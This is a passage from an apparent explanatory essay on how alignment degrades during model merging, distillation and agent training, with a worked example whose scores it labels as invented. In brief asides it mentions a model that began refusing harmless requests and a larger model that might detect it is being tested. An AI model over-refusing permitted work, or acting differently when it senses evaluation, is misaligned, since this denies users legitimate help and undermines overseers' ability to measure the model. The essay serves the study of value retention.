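Merging models often keeps only part of each model's strengths. In the table above, merging the safety-trained model with the original kept 56% of the gain in resisting harmful requests and recovered 69% of the lost instruction following. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62% and 78%. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which merged models behaved unsafely even though each component was safe. Their scores on ordinary tasks barely changed, so a developer needs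 to compare the merged model's values with those of every component.

Roy and colleagues propose merging models with a penalty on changes in the directions that matter most to alignment. They report better alignment in five model families without a loss of skill. One of their main measures is how clearly the network separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. That separation could stay clear even if the network lost finer distinctions.

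Distillation trains one network to imitate the specialists. It takes more compute than merging because it requires further training, but the new network can be larger than any of the specialists. The new network can also copy their faults. If it is the same size as the specialists and capacity is short, it will lose some of what they learned, as a merged network would.

### One decision from start to finish

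Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model to act as an agent, and its value scores fall. The developer replays refusals during the agent training, then trains a 32-billion-parameter model in exactly the same way. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Paired moral cases judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, before agent training | 96% | 74% |
| 8 billion, after agent training | 81% | 58% |
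| 8 billion, agent training with replay | 95% | 59% |
| 32 billion, before agent training | 97% | 79% |
| 32 billion, agent training with replay | 97% | 77% |

With replay, the small model still loses 15 points on the paired cases, while the large one loses two. If each score has an independent standard error of two points, that 13-point difference is unlikely to be chance. This supports the explanation that the small model is short of capacity, because dilution alone should have hurt both models about equally.

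But overwriting could produce the same pattern, because it often does more damage in small networks. The replay contained only refusals, so it didn't protect the finer distinctions and may even have harmed them, as it did when Mistral began refusing harmless requests. The large model might also have detected that it was being tested.

A capacity shortage is unlikely to explain the weakened values if the only agent training was pass-or-fail RL, which adds very little to what a model must store. A shortage is much more plausible if the developer also mid-trained the model on hundreds of billions of tokens of code.

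Before trying the larger model, the developer should repeat the small model's agent training with paired moral cases added to the replay data, and train the model to match its earlier predictions on those cases. If it then does well on new pairs and remains as good an agent, it had enough capacity for both. If its score on the pairs improves only when its agent skill falls, the developer can increase the amount of replay in steps, in both the small model and the large one. A trade-off that persists in the small model but disappears in the large one would be strong evidence that the small model lacks capacity.

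If a larger model keeps both its capabilities and its values, that doesn't prove the small network lacked capacity, because a better training method might fit both into it. The developer could still reasonably choose the larger model because it keeps both. But if the real cause was that training overwrote the values, the larger model may only be losing its distinctions more slowly, and the developer would need to repeat the paired test after every further round of agent training.
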